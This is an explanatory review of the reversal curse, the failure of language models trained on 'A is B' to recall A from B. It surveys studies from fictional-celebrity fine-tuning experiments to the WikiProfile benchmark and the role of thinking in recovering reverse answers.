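# Why Language Models Trained Left to Right Fail at Backward Inference, and What This Shows About Their Representations

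## Predicting forward and inferring backward

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" to produce A when prompted with B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named it in *The Reversal Curse*. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. A model trained on the fact only in that order may correctly answer who Tereshkova was, but do no better than chance when asked who the first woman in space was. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, and *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) still lists one-way recall of trained facts among the drawbacks of storing knowledge in a model's parameters.

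The failure is odd because the same rules of probability apply in both directions. Explaining it requires some background on how these models learn.

### Tokens, loss and entropy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A next-token predictor (also called an autoregressive or forward-trained model) takes the tokens so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four continuations: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

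Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all positions in the text. A token the model is scored on is called a prediction target. Every token in a training text is a prediction target once per reading, with only the tokens to its left as context.

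No amount of training brings the loss to zero on text that is partly unpredictable. The floor is the entropy of the text. In 1951 Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, described it as the average number of binary digits per letter that the most efficient code would need. For a source that produces outcome x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

which comes to one bit for a fair coin. The expected loss of a model is this entropy plus a second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. So the loss has a part that belongs to the text and a part that belongs to the model's mistakes.

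### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it reads a particular text, so they differ from one text to the next. A prompt therefore changes the activations but not the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights through training. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) contrasts it with the knowledge that the context supplies.

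A model's success with a fact in its prompt is no guide to its success with the same fact in its weights. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models of between one and eight billion parameters 50 examples containing facts about invented words. With the examples in the prompt, all four models recalled the facts every time. When the researchers instead trained the models on the examples for 2 or 20 updates and removed them from the prompt, accuracy never rose above 5%. It was still 4.67% on the one model they trained for 200 updates. This result is not yet evidence about reversal, because the test did not involve direction and such brief training is a poor way to store facts.

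The contrast is just as sharp for reversal. Berglund and colleagues report that a model with "A is B" in its prompt infers "B is A" without trouble, so the models can evidently carry out the logical step. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) treat the reversal curse as a clear symptom of a wider problem, that models use information stored in their weights less flexibly than information in the prompt.

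### The chain rule in both directions

Let a be a name and b a description. The joint probability p(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together, and p(b|a) is the probability of the description given the name. The chain rule of probability splits the joint probability in either order:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b|a) = p(b) p(a|b).

An example collection contains eight statements about four people. "Ada is a composer" appears four times, "Ben is a painter" twice, and "Cleo is a painter" and "Dan is a painter" once each. The joint probabilities are therefore 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

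| Name | Composer | Painter | p(name) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ben | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Dan | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| p(description) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

For Ben the forward split is p(Ben) × p(painter|Ben) = 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. The backward split is p(painter) × p(Ben|painter) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Anyone who has the whole table can answer both kinds of question: reading along Ben's row gives his occupation, and reading down the painter column gives the painters and their odds. Someone who has only the forward probabilities can still get the backward ones with Bayes' rule,

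p(a|b) = p(a) p(b|a) / Σ p(a′) p(b|a′),

where the sum runs over every name a′. A perfect model of the joint distribution would thus hold everything needed to go from description to name.

The total uncertainty is also the same either way. If the name comes first, it carries 1.75 bits of entropy and the description adds none, since each person has one occupation. If the description comes first, it carries 1 bit and the name adds 0.75. In general, H(A) + H(B|A) = H(B) + H(A|B). Shannon noted this equality for English read backward, and *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to any fixed order of the tokens. The proof writes each conditional probability as a ratio of two joint probabilities. When the ratios are multiplied, everything cancels except the joint probability of the whole sequence, which does not depend on the order.

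The total is fixed, but how it divides among the tokens can change a good deal. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, work this out for the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written as A × B = CD. In the forward direction, each factor contributes ln 9, about 2.2 nats, and the product contributes nothing because the factors determine it. In the backward direction, 3 × 4 = 12 starts with its final 2. Twelve of the 81 products end in 2, so that digit contributes ln(81/12), or 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve equal 12, so the 1 contributes 1.10. One of the four has 4 as its second factor, so the 4 contributes 1.39, and the 3 then contributes nothing. The total is about 4.4 nats in both directions.

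None of this makes a trained model reversible. On the sentence "Ada is a composer", the loss contains a term for "Ada" at the start and a term for "composer" after "Ada", but none for "Ada" after "composer". According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), training on "A is B" directly reinforces the prediction of B from A but not of A from B. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-token sequence to show that a model can fit one split of the joint probability very well and the other badly. Bayes' rule would convert one split into the other, but it needs a sum over every candidate name, and next-token training does not directly reward a model for computing that sum when it reads a description. According to Luo and colleagues, doing the conversion from outside, by sampling from the model, is computationally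 infeasible for large bodies of text.

"Ada is a composer" and "The composer is Ada" are different strings. If the eight statements all put the name first, a model can fit them perfectly and still give any answer to a prompt that starts with "The composer is", because no such string occurs. But in real text, people state facts in both orders, often within one document, so a sentence in one order is evidence that the other order will turn up too. Berglund and colleagues argue that a good learner would pick up this regularity and raise the probability of the reversed sentence, and they describe the reversal curse as a failure to do so. The missing loss term explains why nothing forces a model to learn the reverse, but not why the model doesn't generalize to it anyway.

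### Three tasks that researchers call backward

In reverse recall, a model trained left to right is given the second item of a fact from its training data and must produce the first, with the fact stored only in its weights. Forward recall is producing the second item from the first. To test reverse recall, Berglund and colleagues trained models on the invented fact that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

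Previous-token prediction needs a separate model, which researchers train on text with the token order reversed, so that it reads the end of each passage first. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in reading order and found a small gap in loss. For one medium-sized pair, the backward model's final loss in English was 0.76% higher. Shannon had earlier run a similar test with a human reader, counting correct first guesses. The reader guessed the next letter correctly 70 times in a 101-letter sample and the preceding letter 66 times in another sample, though the backward task felt much harder.

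Retrodiction is the inference of an earlier or hidden state from later observations. "Backward" here refers to time in the world, and the model may still read from left to right. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess games in two layouts, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board before the moves. A model can work out the final board by applying the moves in order. To predict the moves from the board, it must infer earlier positions that the text has not shown, and the models trained on that layout ended with a higher loss. The paper also cites Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name when the text reveals it, a model must have worked out from the clues who did it, whereas the writer may have picked the murderer first.

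The results do not support treating evidence about one of these tasks as evidence about another. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on artificial key–value pairs and on the same sequences with all tokens reversed. It answered 100% of forward questions and none of the backward ones. This is partly because reversing the tokens turns "Uriah Hawthorne" into "Hawthorne Uriah", so the model trains on a sequence that is not the answer to any ordinary question. A loss gap of under 1% also does not look like the same phenomenon as recall that drops to zero.

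The symmetry of next-token loss does not predict how well a model recalls facts in reverse. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that the loss does not distinguish between directions, since reversing the whole corpus gives an equivalent training problem, and attributes part of the reversal curse to this symmetry. But the symmetry relates two models, each trained and tested in its own reading order, while reverse recall tests one model in the order it was not trained on.

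Retrodiction differs again, because the difficulty may lie in the computation. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is believed to be very hard, even though the product contains the same information. Finzi and colleagues use such cases to argue that order matters for any learner with limited computing power, even when the entropies are equal. Connecting *Abyssal Melodies* with Uriah Hawthorne takes only a lookup in either direction, which suggests that the reversal curse isn't caused by the difficulty of inverting a computation. A model that solves a murder mystery works from clues in its prompt, where reversal gives models little trouble.

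### Minimal memory and latent knowledge

One candidate explanation comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how much a predictor of a random process must remember. It groups pasts that give the same probabilities for the future into forward causal states, and futures that give the same probabilities for the past into reverse causal states. Some processes need more memory in one direction than in the other, even though their entropy per symbol is the same in both. The chain rule allows this asymmetry. However, the theory describes ideal predictors of a known process, so it is not clear whether it explains the backward failures of a trained network that has seen a fact in one order. The answer could differ between reverse recall, previous-token prediction and retrodiction.

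Failures on reverse questions also matter for eliciting latent knowledge, which is information that a model has learned but does not report when asked in the ordinary way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot reach. On the paper's benchmark, frontier models encode nearly all the facts but still often fail to recall them, and letting a model reason before it answers recovers a substantial share of the facts it would otherwise miss. A model that fails a reverse question could have stored the answer in a form that it can reach with similar help. Its weights might instead contain a route from A to B but none from B to A, in which case no rewording of the reverse question would work. An auditor who asks only in the reverse direction would get the same wrong answer in both cases, and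 also from a model that had never been trained on the fact.

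## Invented celebrity facts taught in one order and asked in the other

To test whether a model can reverse a fact, researchers have to know in which order the fact appeared in its training data. This is nearly impossible to establish for text from the internet, since a well-known fact usually appears there in both orders. Berglund and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by making up the facts. Their scores are dated, because they tested GPT-3 and the first Llama models, which are now several generations old, but later researchers have reused both their method and their data.

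### Thirty facts in each order

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions of fictional people, then paired them at random. Each description fits only one person. For example, Daphne Barrington is the director of a virtual reality work, *A Journey Through Time*. The researchers split the facts into three subsets of 30. In the first, the name always came before the description, and in the second, the description always came first. In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 documents, each a single short sentence.

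The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, which had already finished its general training, by training it further on these documents. For the two one-order subsets, they tested each fact with ten new prompts and counted only exact matches as correct. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

| Order of the fact in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
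|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% score is lower than the 96.7% score partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names. Both scores are high enough to show that the model had stored facts from both subsets.

A wrong answer is fairly weak evidence that a model has learned nothing, because it shows only that the model ranked another continuation first. Training could have raised the correct name from ten-thousandth place to second, and accuracy would still be zero. So the researchers also compared the probabilities of correct and wrong names. For each name-first fact, they prompted the model with the description and recorded the log-probability of the correct name, averaged over the ten prompts, then did the same for a random wrong name from the fine-tuning data. If training had created even a faint link from description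 to name, the correct names should have higher log-probabilities on average.

The models did not give the correct name a detectably higher probability than a random one. Four model sizes with three training runs each gave 12 comparisons, and neither of two statistical tests found a significant difference in any of them. In 11 of the 12, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one. With only 30 facts per comparison, the tests could have missed a very small effect. The comparison would also be a little too strict if some of the random names came from the description-first subset, because the model had learned to produce those names after descriptions.

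When Berglund, Tong and colleagues presented the work online, readers objected that "A is B" often can't be reversed in ordinary English. For example, "an apple is red" doesn't mean that red is an apple. A model that can't tell which kind of "is" a sentence uses might therefore be right not to infer the reverse. The researchers replied that such a model should still raise the probability of the reversed statement somewhat, and GPT-3 did not raise it at all.

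### Changes that made no difference

Reverse accuracy stayed near zero under all 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size that the researchers tried on the smallest GPT-3, and also when they switched to a Llama model. Larger models did no better than small ones. The paraphrases, which had helped models generalize in the group's earlier work, did not help here. A larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each, did not help either. On that dataset, the smallest GPT-3 correctly answered 99.9% of the description-first questions in the trained order and none in reverse.

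The researchers also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a set of artificial vectors placed before the prompt. After training on 30 wordings of the Daphne Barrington fact, the model's loss on the reversed fact was about the same as its loss on her name paired with unrelated descriptions.

The facts stated in both orders might seem the most promising of these aids, since they show the model the very pattern it needs. But there were only 30 of them. Another experiment in the same paper gives the idea a better chance. (The paper's second experiment used real celebrities, and nobody outside the companies knows in which order the models met those facts.)

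In Experiment 3, Llama models learned from instructions how to answer questions. Some models read instructions that put the question first, such as an instruction to answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". Others read instructions that put the answer first, such as an instruction to say "Charlotte's Web" when they see that question. Each version had 1,100 question–answer pairs. For 1,000 of these, the training data also included the question followed directly by its answer. The researchers tested the models on the remaining 100.

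Models trained on question-first instructions answered more than 80% of these correctly. Models trained on answer-first instructions stayed below 7%, which the authors attribute to chance, because a model can sometimes be right by repeating a trained answer that happens to fit the question. The answer-first models had seen 1,000 pairs in both orders and still did not generalize the pattern to the other 100. The ambiguity of "is" can't explain this result, because an instruction to give an answer on seeing a question makes clear that the answer follows the question.

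Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result of this kind is hard to establish, because some setup that they never tried might work.

### The same fact in the prompt

To test whether GPT-3 models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, the researchers showed each model three solved examples, then stated a new fact in one order and asked about it in the other. Across four model sizes and both orders, accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight cases and 96.67% in the other, with the smallest model.

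So the model can take the logical step, and its zero scores after fine-tuning must have another cause. When the fact is in the prompt, all of it comes before the question, so a model that reads from left to right can find the description and pick up the name next to it. After fine-tuning, the model has to produce the name from the description alone.

This is an easy test of logic, because a model could pass it by copying the name from the prompt. It shows that the models can use the equivalence when the prompt contains both halves, but not that they understand identity in general. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) provides better evidence through a controlled study that separates the order of the training text from the meaning of inverse relations. It attributes the failures to the order of the text and finds no sign that the models misunderstand the relations.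 When training included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

### Evidence from pretraining

Two other studies from 2023 suggest that facts learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training, are also tied to the order in which they are stated. Some readers of the original paper blamed fine-tuning, because they thought a few thousand extra sentences may change a finished model only superficially, whereas facts learned in pretraining might be less tied to their order.

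Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name and gave six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The researchers then taught the models to answer inverse questions, such as who was born on a given date in a given city. They trained on questions about half of the people and tested on the other half, so the models had plenty of practice with this type of question before the test.

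Accuracy on inverse search was near zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Mixing the questions into pretraining did not help, nor did larger models or 50 times as much data. In the forward direction, models that had seen five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person recalled the attributes with more than 96% accuracy. Inverse search improved only when the biographies put some attributes before the first mention of the name. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative models cannot perform inverse search at all. Their experiments cannot prove a claim that strong, though nothing in their results contradicts it.

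In the online discussion, Berglund and colleagues had said that a text of the form "A is B. A is also C" contains both orders, so the reversal curse should not apply to it. One variant of Allen-Zhu and Li's training data used biographies of this form, in which every sentence began with the full name. From the second sentence on, the name came after at least one attribute, yet inverse search still failed, probably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence and never had to recall it from the attributes. Coda-Forno and colleagues found in 2026 that reverse recall requires training in which the first item is a prediction target. The biographies suggest that the model must also be unable to predict that item by copying it.

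Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, because they had no control over GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 was able to find the preceding verse in the Bible when it wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the text for the new number.

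The second study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), estimated how much adding a particular text to the training data would change the probability of a given answer. It used models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the statement that the first president of the United States was George Washington, the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name.

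The researchers then tested invented facts, including that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Texts that gave the office before the name strongly influenced the model's probability of answering "Zorald Pfaff", however they were worded. Texts that gave the name first had a much weaker influence, though not zero. When the researchers deleted the office from the name-first text, the influence stayed the same. It therefore came only from the appearance of the name, which makes "Zorald Pfaff" a little more probable everywhere, and not from the link between the man and the office.

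Translation gave a similar result. For a query asking the largest model to translate English into Mandarin, one text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116. Swapping the order of the two languages reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

These are estimates, since nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model for each text. Grosse and colleagues point out that the method measures small changes around the final weights, so it could miss ways of generalizing across word order that develop over the course of training. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The influence results are best taken as support for the training experiments, which measure the failure directly.

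### Multiple-choice questions

All the tests so far required the model to produce the missing item. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six newer chat models on the two one-order subsets of the same invented celebrity facts and added a multiple-choice test. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters are typical of the six. The scores for open questions measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the response.

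| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse, but the multiple-choice scores follow a different pattern. After name-first training, the model picked the right name for a description 78.3% of the time, although it could almost never produce that name without options. After description-first training, it scored close to chance in both directions, even the one it could answer without options. The same pattern appeared in two 70-billion-parameter models and in tests with invented book titles and plots.

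Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a weakness in backward recall, and that models do understand that A and B are equivalent. The first claim is well supported. A model that cannot name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* may still have enough information to pick Uriah Hawthorne out of a list.

The second half is less secure, because the prompt lists the names as options. A model trained with names first can recall the description for each name and compare it with the question, so it could answer a reverse question without any reverse recall. This would also explain why description-first training fails, since the model then can't recall descriptions from the names in the options. If the models had stored one symmetric link between name and description, the order in training should not matter so much.

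Lin and colleagues found evidence for this route when they asked four of the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. When the question gave a description and the options were names, the models began the fact with a name in 82% to 97% of cases after name-first training, and in 71% to 89% after description-first training. In one example, a model that had learned the description-first fact about Hawthorne wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* and chose Pendleton. The researchers call this tendency to start from names a thinking bias. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not remove it.

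The claim that models learn nothing in reverse is therefore too broad. In these experiments, training on "A is B" gives a model no detectable ability to recall A from B, but the model does learn to get from A to B, which can help it answer reverse questions when A appears in the context. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5, a newer model, recalls fewer facts in reverse but finds reverse multiple-choice questions no harder than direct ones. They take this to mean that models have learned the association in both directions, but the model might instead be working forward from the answer options.

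### How people compare

People also find some things harder to recall backward. Few can recite the alphabet in reverse as quickly as forward, and psychologists have studied the same effect in the recall of lists. An online essay, *The "Reversal Curse": You Still Aren't Antropomorphising Enough*, argues on these grounds that the curse is an ordinary feature of associative memory and is not evidence that models lack logic. Berglund and colleagues accept the parallel but know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models, which showed no ability to generalize backward at all.

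In the online discussion, they also guessed that people, like language models, may learn in one direction. Someone who wants to remember that *casa* means "house" often repeats the two words in turn, and so practises both orders. People might also recall a fact forward and then work out the reverse. The researchers called this highly speculative, and at the time no one had given people and language models the same material to learn.

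In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), Han and McClelland taught 72 people an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. The participants learned it from true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 67 to 70 billion parameters on the same statements. They then tested the participants and the models on the original statements, reversed versions and comparisons between celebrities further apart in the ranking.

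By the end of training, the fine-tuned models got every learned statement right but scored at chance on the reversed ones. The 54 participants who learned the material well enough to continue averaged about 90% or 86% on the whole test, depending on the ranking, and did well on the reversed statements too. With the learned statements in the prompt, the models improved considerably but still did not match the best participants. The participants took the test after a short break filled with arithmetic, so the comparison provides little evidence about facts learned years ago.

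Just over half of these participants said they had kept the whole ranking in mind while learning, without being told to. People who relied on a ranking during the test scored near the maximum on every type of question and took about as long over reversed statements as over learned ones. The others, who seem to have memorized the statements one by one, took longer over the reversed ones. This fits the authors' guess that people sometimes work out the reverse on the spot. The fine-tuned models had no chance to do this because they answered immediately.

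## Real facts that current models hold but fail to recall in reverse

The reversal curse also seems to affect facts about real people, which models learn from ordinary text. In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent in each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

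The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. This selection favours the forward direction, but the researchers also counted a reverse question as a success if any of ten tries was correct, which raises the reverse score. The paper also gives a reverse score of 28%, which is probably the average over single tries.

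### What the celebrity test could not control

The researchers suspect that the training data rarely mentions the parent first, because people write about Tom Cruise's mother far more often than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They could not check this because OpenAI has not released the data. Even with the data, it would be hard to separate the effect of the order of the names from the effect of fame. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name is rare in any position, and a model may do badly on questions about rare names in either direction. A shared surname can make the reverse question easier, because it can help the model guess the child.

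Some of GPT-4's failures may also be refusals, because OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and many parents of celebrities are private. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the first Llama models, which had no such training. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child, so refusals can't be the whole explanation. The wording of the prompt also affected the scores, and the researchers say small changes could raise them.

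### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from Google Research and the Technion, has better control over the order of its facts. Calderon and colleagues took the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which are very likely to be in the training data of large models. Each fact links two items. A direct question gives the item that appears first in the article and asks for the later one, so it tests forward recall. A reverse question gives the later item and asks for the earlier one. Other web pages may state the same fact in the opposite order, so the researchers know the order in one likely source but not in all of the training data.

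Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Two questions test whether a model has stored the fact, four test whether it can recall the fact, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking (writing out intermediate text before the answer). Each model answered every question eight times in each setting, and another language model graded the roughly 4.5 million answers.

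Reverse questions were harder to write because many have more than one correct answer. For example, *There's Still Tomorrow* was one of several films that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question asks which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered there. This makes the answer unique, but a model might get it from the director's name alone. The researchers discarded facts whose reverse question was trivial, but some extra clues remain and may raise the reverse scores a little.

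To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers show it the article up to the point where the later item appears. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing item. The fact counts as encoded if, without thinking, the model gets more than half of the graded answers right on at least one task. It counts as recalled only if the model passes the same threshold on all four recall questions, two direct and two reverse.

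The paper's running example is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model's knowledge of this fact could fall into any of five categories.

| Category | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | It cannot complete the passage about Oasis with "the Boardwalk", and it misses at least one recall question even with thinking. |
| Recall failure | It completes the passage but misses at least one recall question, with or without thinking. |
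| Direct recall | It completes the passage and answers all four recall questions without thinking. |
| Recall with thinking | It completes the passage but needs thinking for at least one question, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. |
| Inference without encoding | It cannot complete the passage, but with thinking it works out the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there. |

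Both storage tasks give the model text about Oasis and ask for the Boardwalk, so "encoded" means only that the model can recall the fact in that direction. A model with no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis could still pass both tasks, and would then count as having a recall failure unless thinking helped.

On this measure, GPT-5 encodes 95.3% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98.1%. GPT-5 recalls 61.6% of the facts directly and another 21.5% only with thinking. It encodes a further 12.2% but cannot recall them with or without thinking. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3 Pro are 72.2%, 14.9% and 10.9%.

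Larger models store more facts, but they are not always better at recalling them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, partly because a model can only fail to recall a fact it has stored.

### Recall in both directions

The next table gives the share of encoded facts that five of the models got right in each direction. A fact counts only if the model passed on both wordings of the question. The thinking columns include facts recalled either with or without thinking, so they slightly overstate performance with thinking, because a model sometimes fails to recall a fact with thinking that it recalled without it. The multiple-choice scores are without thinking.

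| Model | Direct | Reverse | Direct, with thinking | Reverse, with thinking | Direct, multiple choice | Reverse, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 81.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 87.9% | 82.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.6% | 62.8% | 81.9% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 84.1% |
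| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 37.0% | 65.2% | 46.4% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

Without thinking or answer options, all 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, though the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 1.5 points. The encoding test might have biased this comparison, because it has the same answers as the direct questions, but the gap remained when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded. It also remained when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. For 40% to 50% of the facts that the larger models did not know, the models failed only on the reverse questions.

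GPT-5's reverse score of 74% is far higher than the near-zero scores in the fine-tuning experiments. But its training data probably states many of these facts in both orders, and a model that can't reverse facts could still answer a reverse question if it had read the fact in that order. The higher score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 has partly overcome the reversal curse. The remaining gap might come from facts that the training data states mostly in one order.

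Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95.8% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the articles and 99.3% of those from the most-read fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 61.2% of the obscure ones and 82.5% of the popular ones. A fact counts as recalled only if the model answers correctly in both directions, so some of this difference could come from obscure facts that appear in its training data in only one order.

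In the multiple-choice test, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. As with the invented celebrities, a model can answer these reverse questions without a stored reverse link by working forward from the options, here from Oasis to the Boardwalk.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are the newest models in the study, and an August 2026 summary by Calderon and colleagues covers the same 13 models. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for models released in the second half of 2026. Within the study, newer versions were not always better. GPT-5.2 encoded fewer of the facts than GPT-5, and even with thinking, it had a gap of about five points between the directions, compared with two for GPT-5.

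### How thinking can recover a reverse answer

A multiple-choice question gives the model the right name. A model that reasons before answering can generate the name itself. If asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it might list well-known Manchester bands and try to recall where each first played. When it gets to Oasis, it recalls the Boardwalk, because going from band to venue is the forward direction. The whole fact is then in its context, where the model can easily reverse it. The model only needs enough of a clue to include Oasis in its list.

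The results from WikiProfile fit this account but do not establish it. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored. They reject the idea that thinking just varies the answers until one happens to be right, because these models gave the correct answer more consistently with thinking.

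Checking candidates would produce the same pattern, because each check relies on a stored forward fact. The researchers measured final answers, not the reasoning steps, so their results can't show whether a model checks candidates or uses thinking to reach a hidden link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

The reasoning text gives some support for candidate checking. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined what models write before they answer simple factual questions. The models rarely wrote a chain of logical steps, and more often listed possible answers, recalled related facts or described how they would search for the answer. The study did not separate direct from reverse questions, but its experiments show two ways that thinking helps recall.

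One way reasoning helps is by giving the model extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. On 1,000 difficult questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and adding more of it beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

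The other is that related facts help the model recall the answer. When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning turned off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off again and gave the model the facts from its own list, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly, but it failed when they gave it filler of similar length instead.

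Across the whole dataset, lists of recalled facts also helped more than filler. But the researchers had removed every statement that tied the answer directly to the question. In the Oasis example, they would have removed the statement that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, which confirms the candidate. The experiment therefore shows how a name might become a candidate, but does not test whether the model checks it.

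### Where thinking fails

Checking candidates works only if the right name is among them. The Boardwalk suggests Manchester, which narrows the candidates to a fairly short list of bands. The name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" offers almost no clues, so a model without a direct link from it to Tom Cruise might have to check thousands of celebrities.

Checking also fails if forward recall is wrong. A model that misremembers where another band first played could settle on that band. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to verify the facts in the model's reasoning. On the same set of difficult questions, the model answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all the facts it recalled were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. This is partly because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared several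 attempts at the same question.

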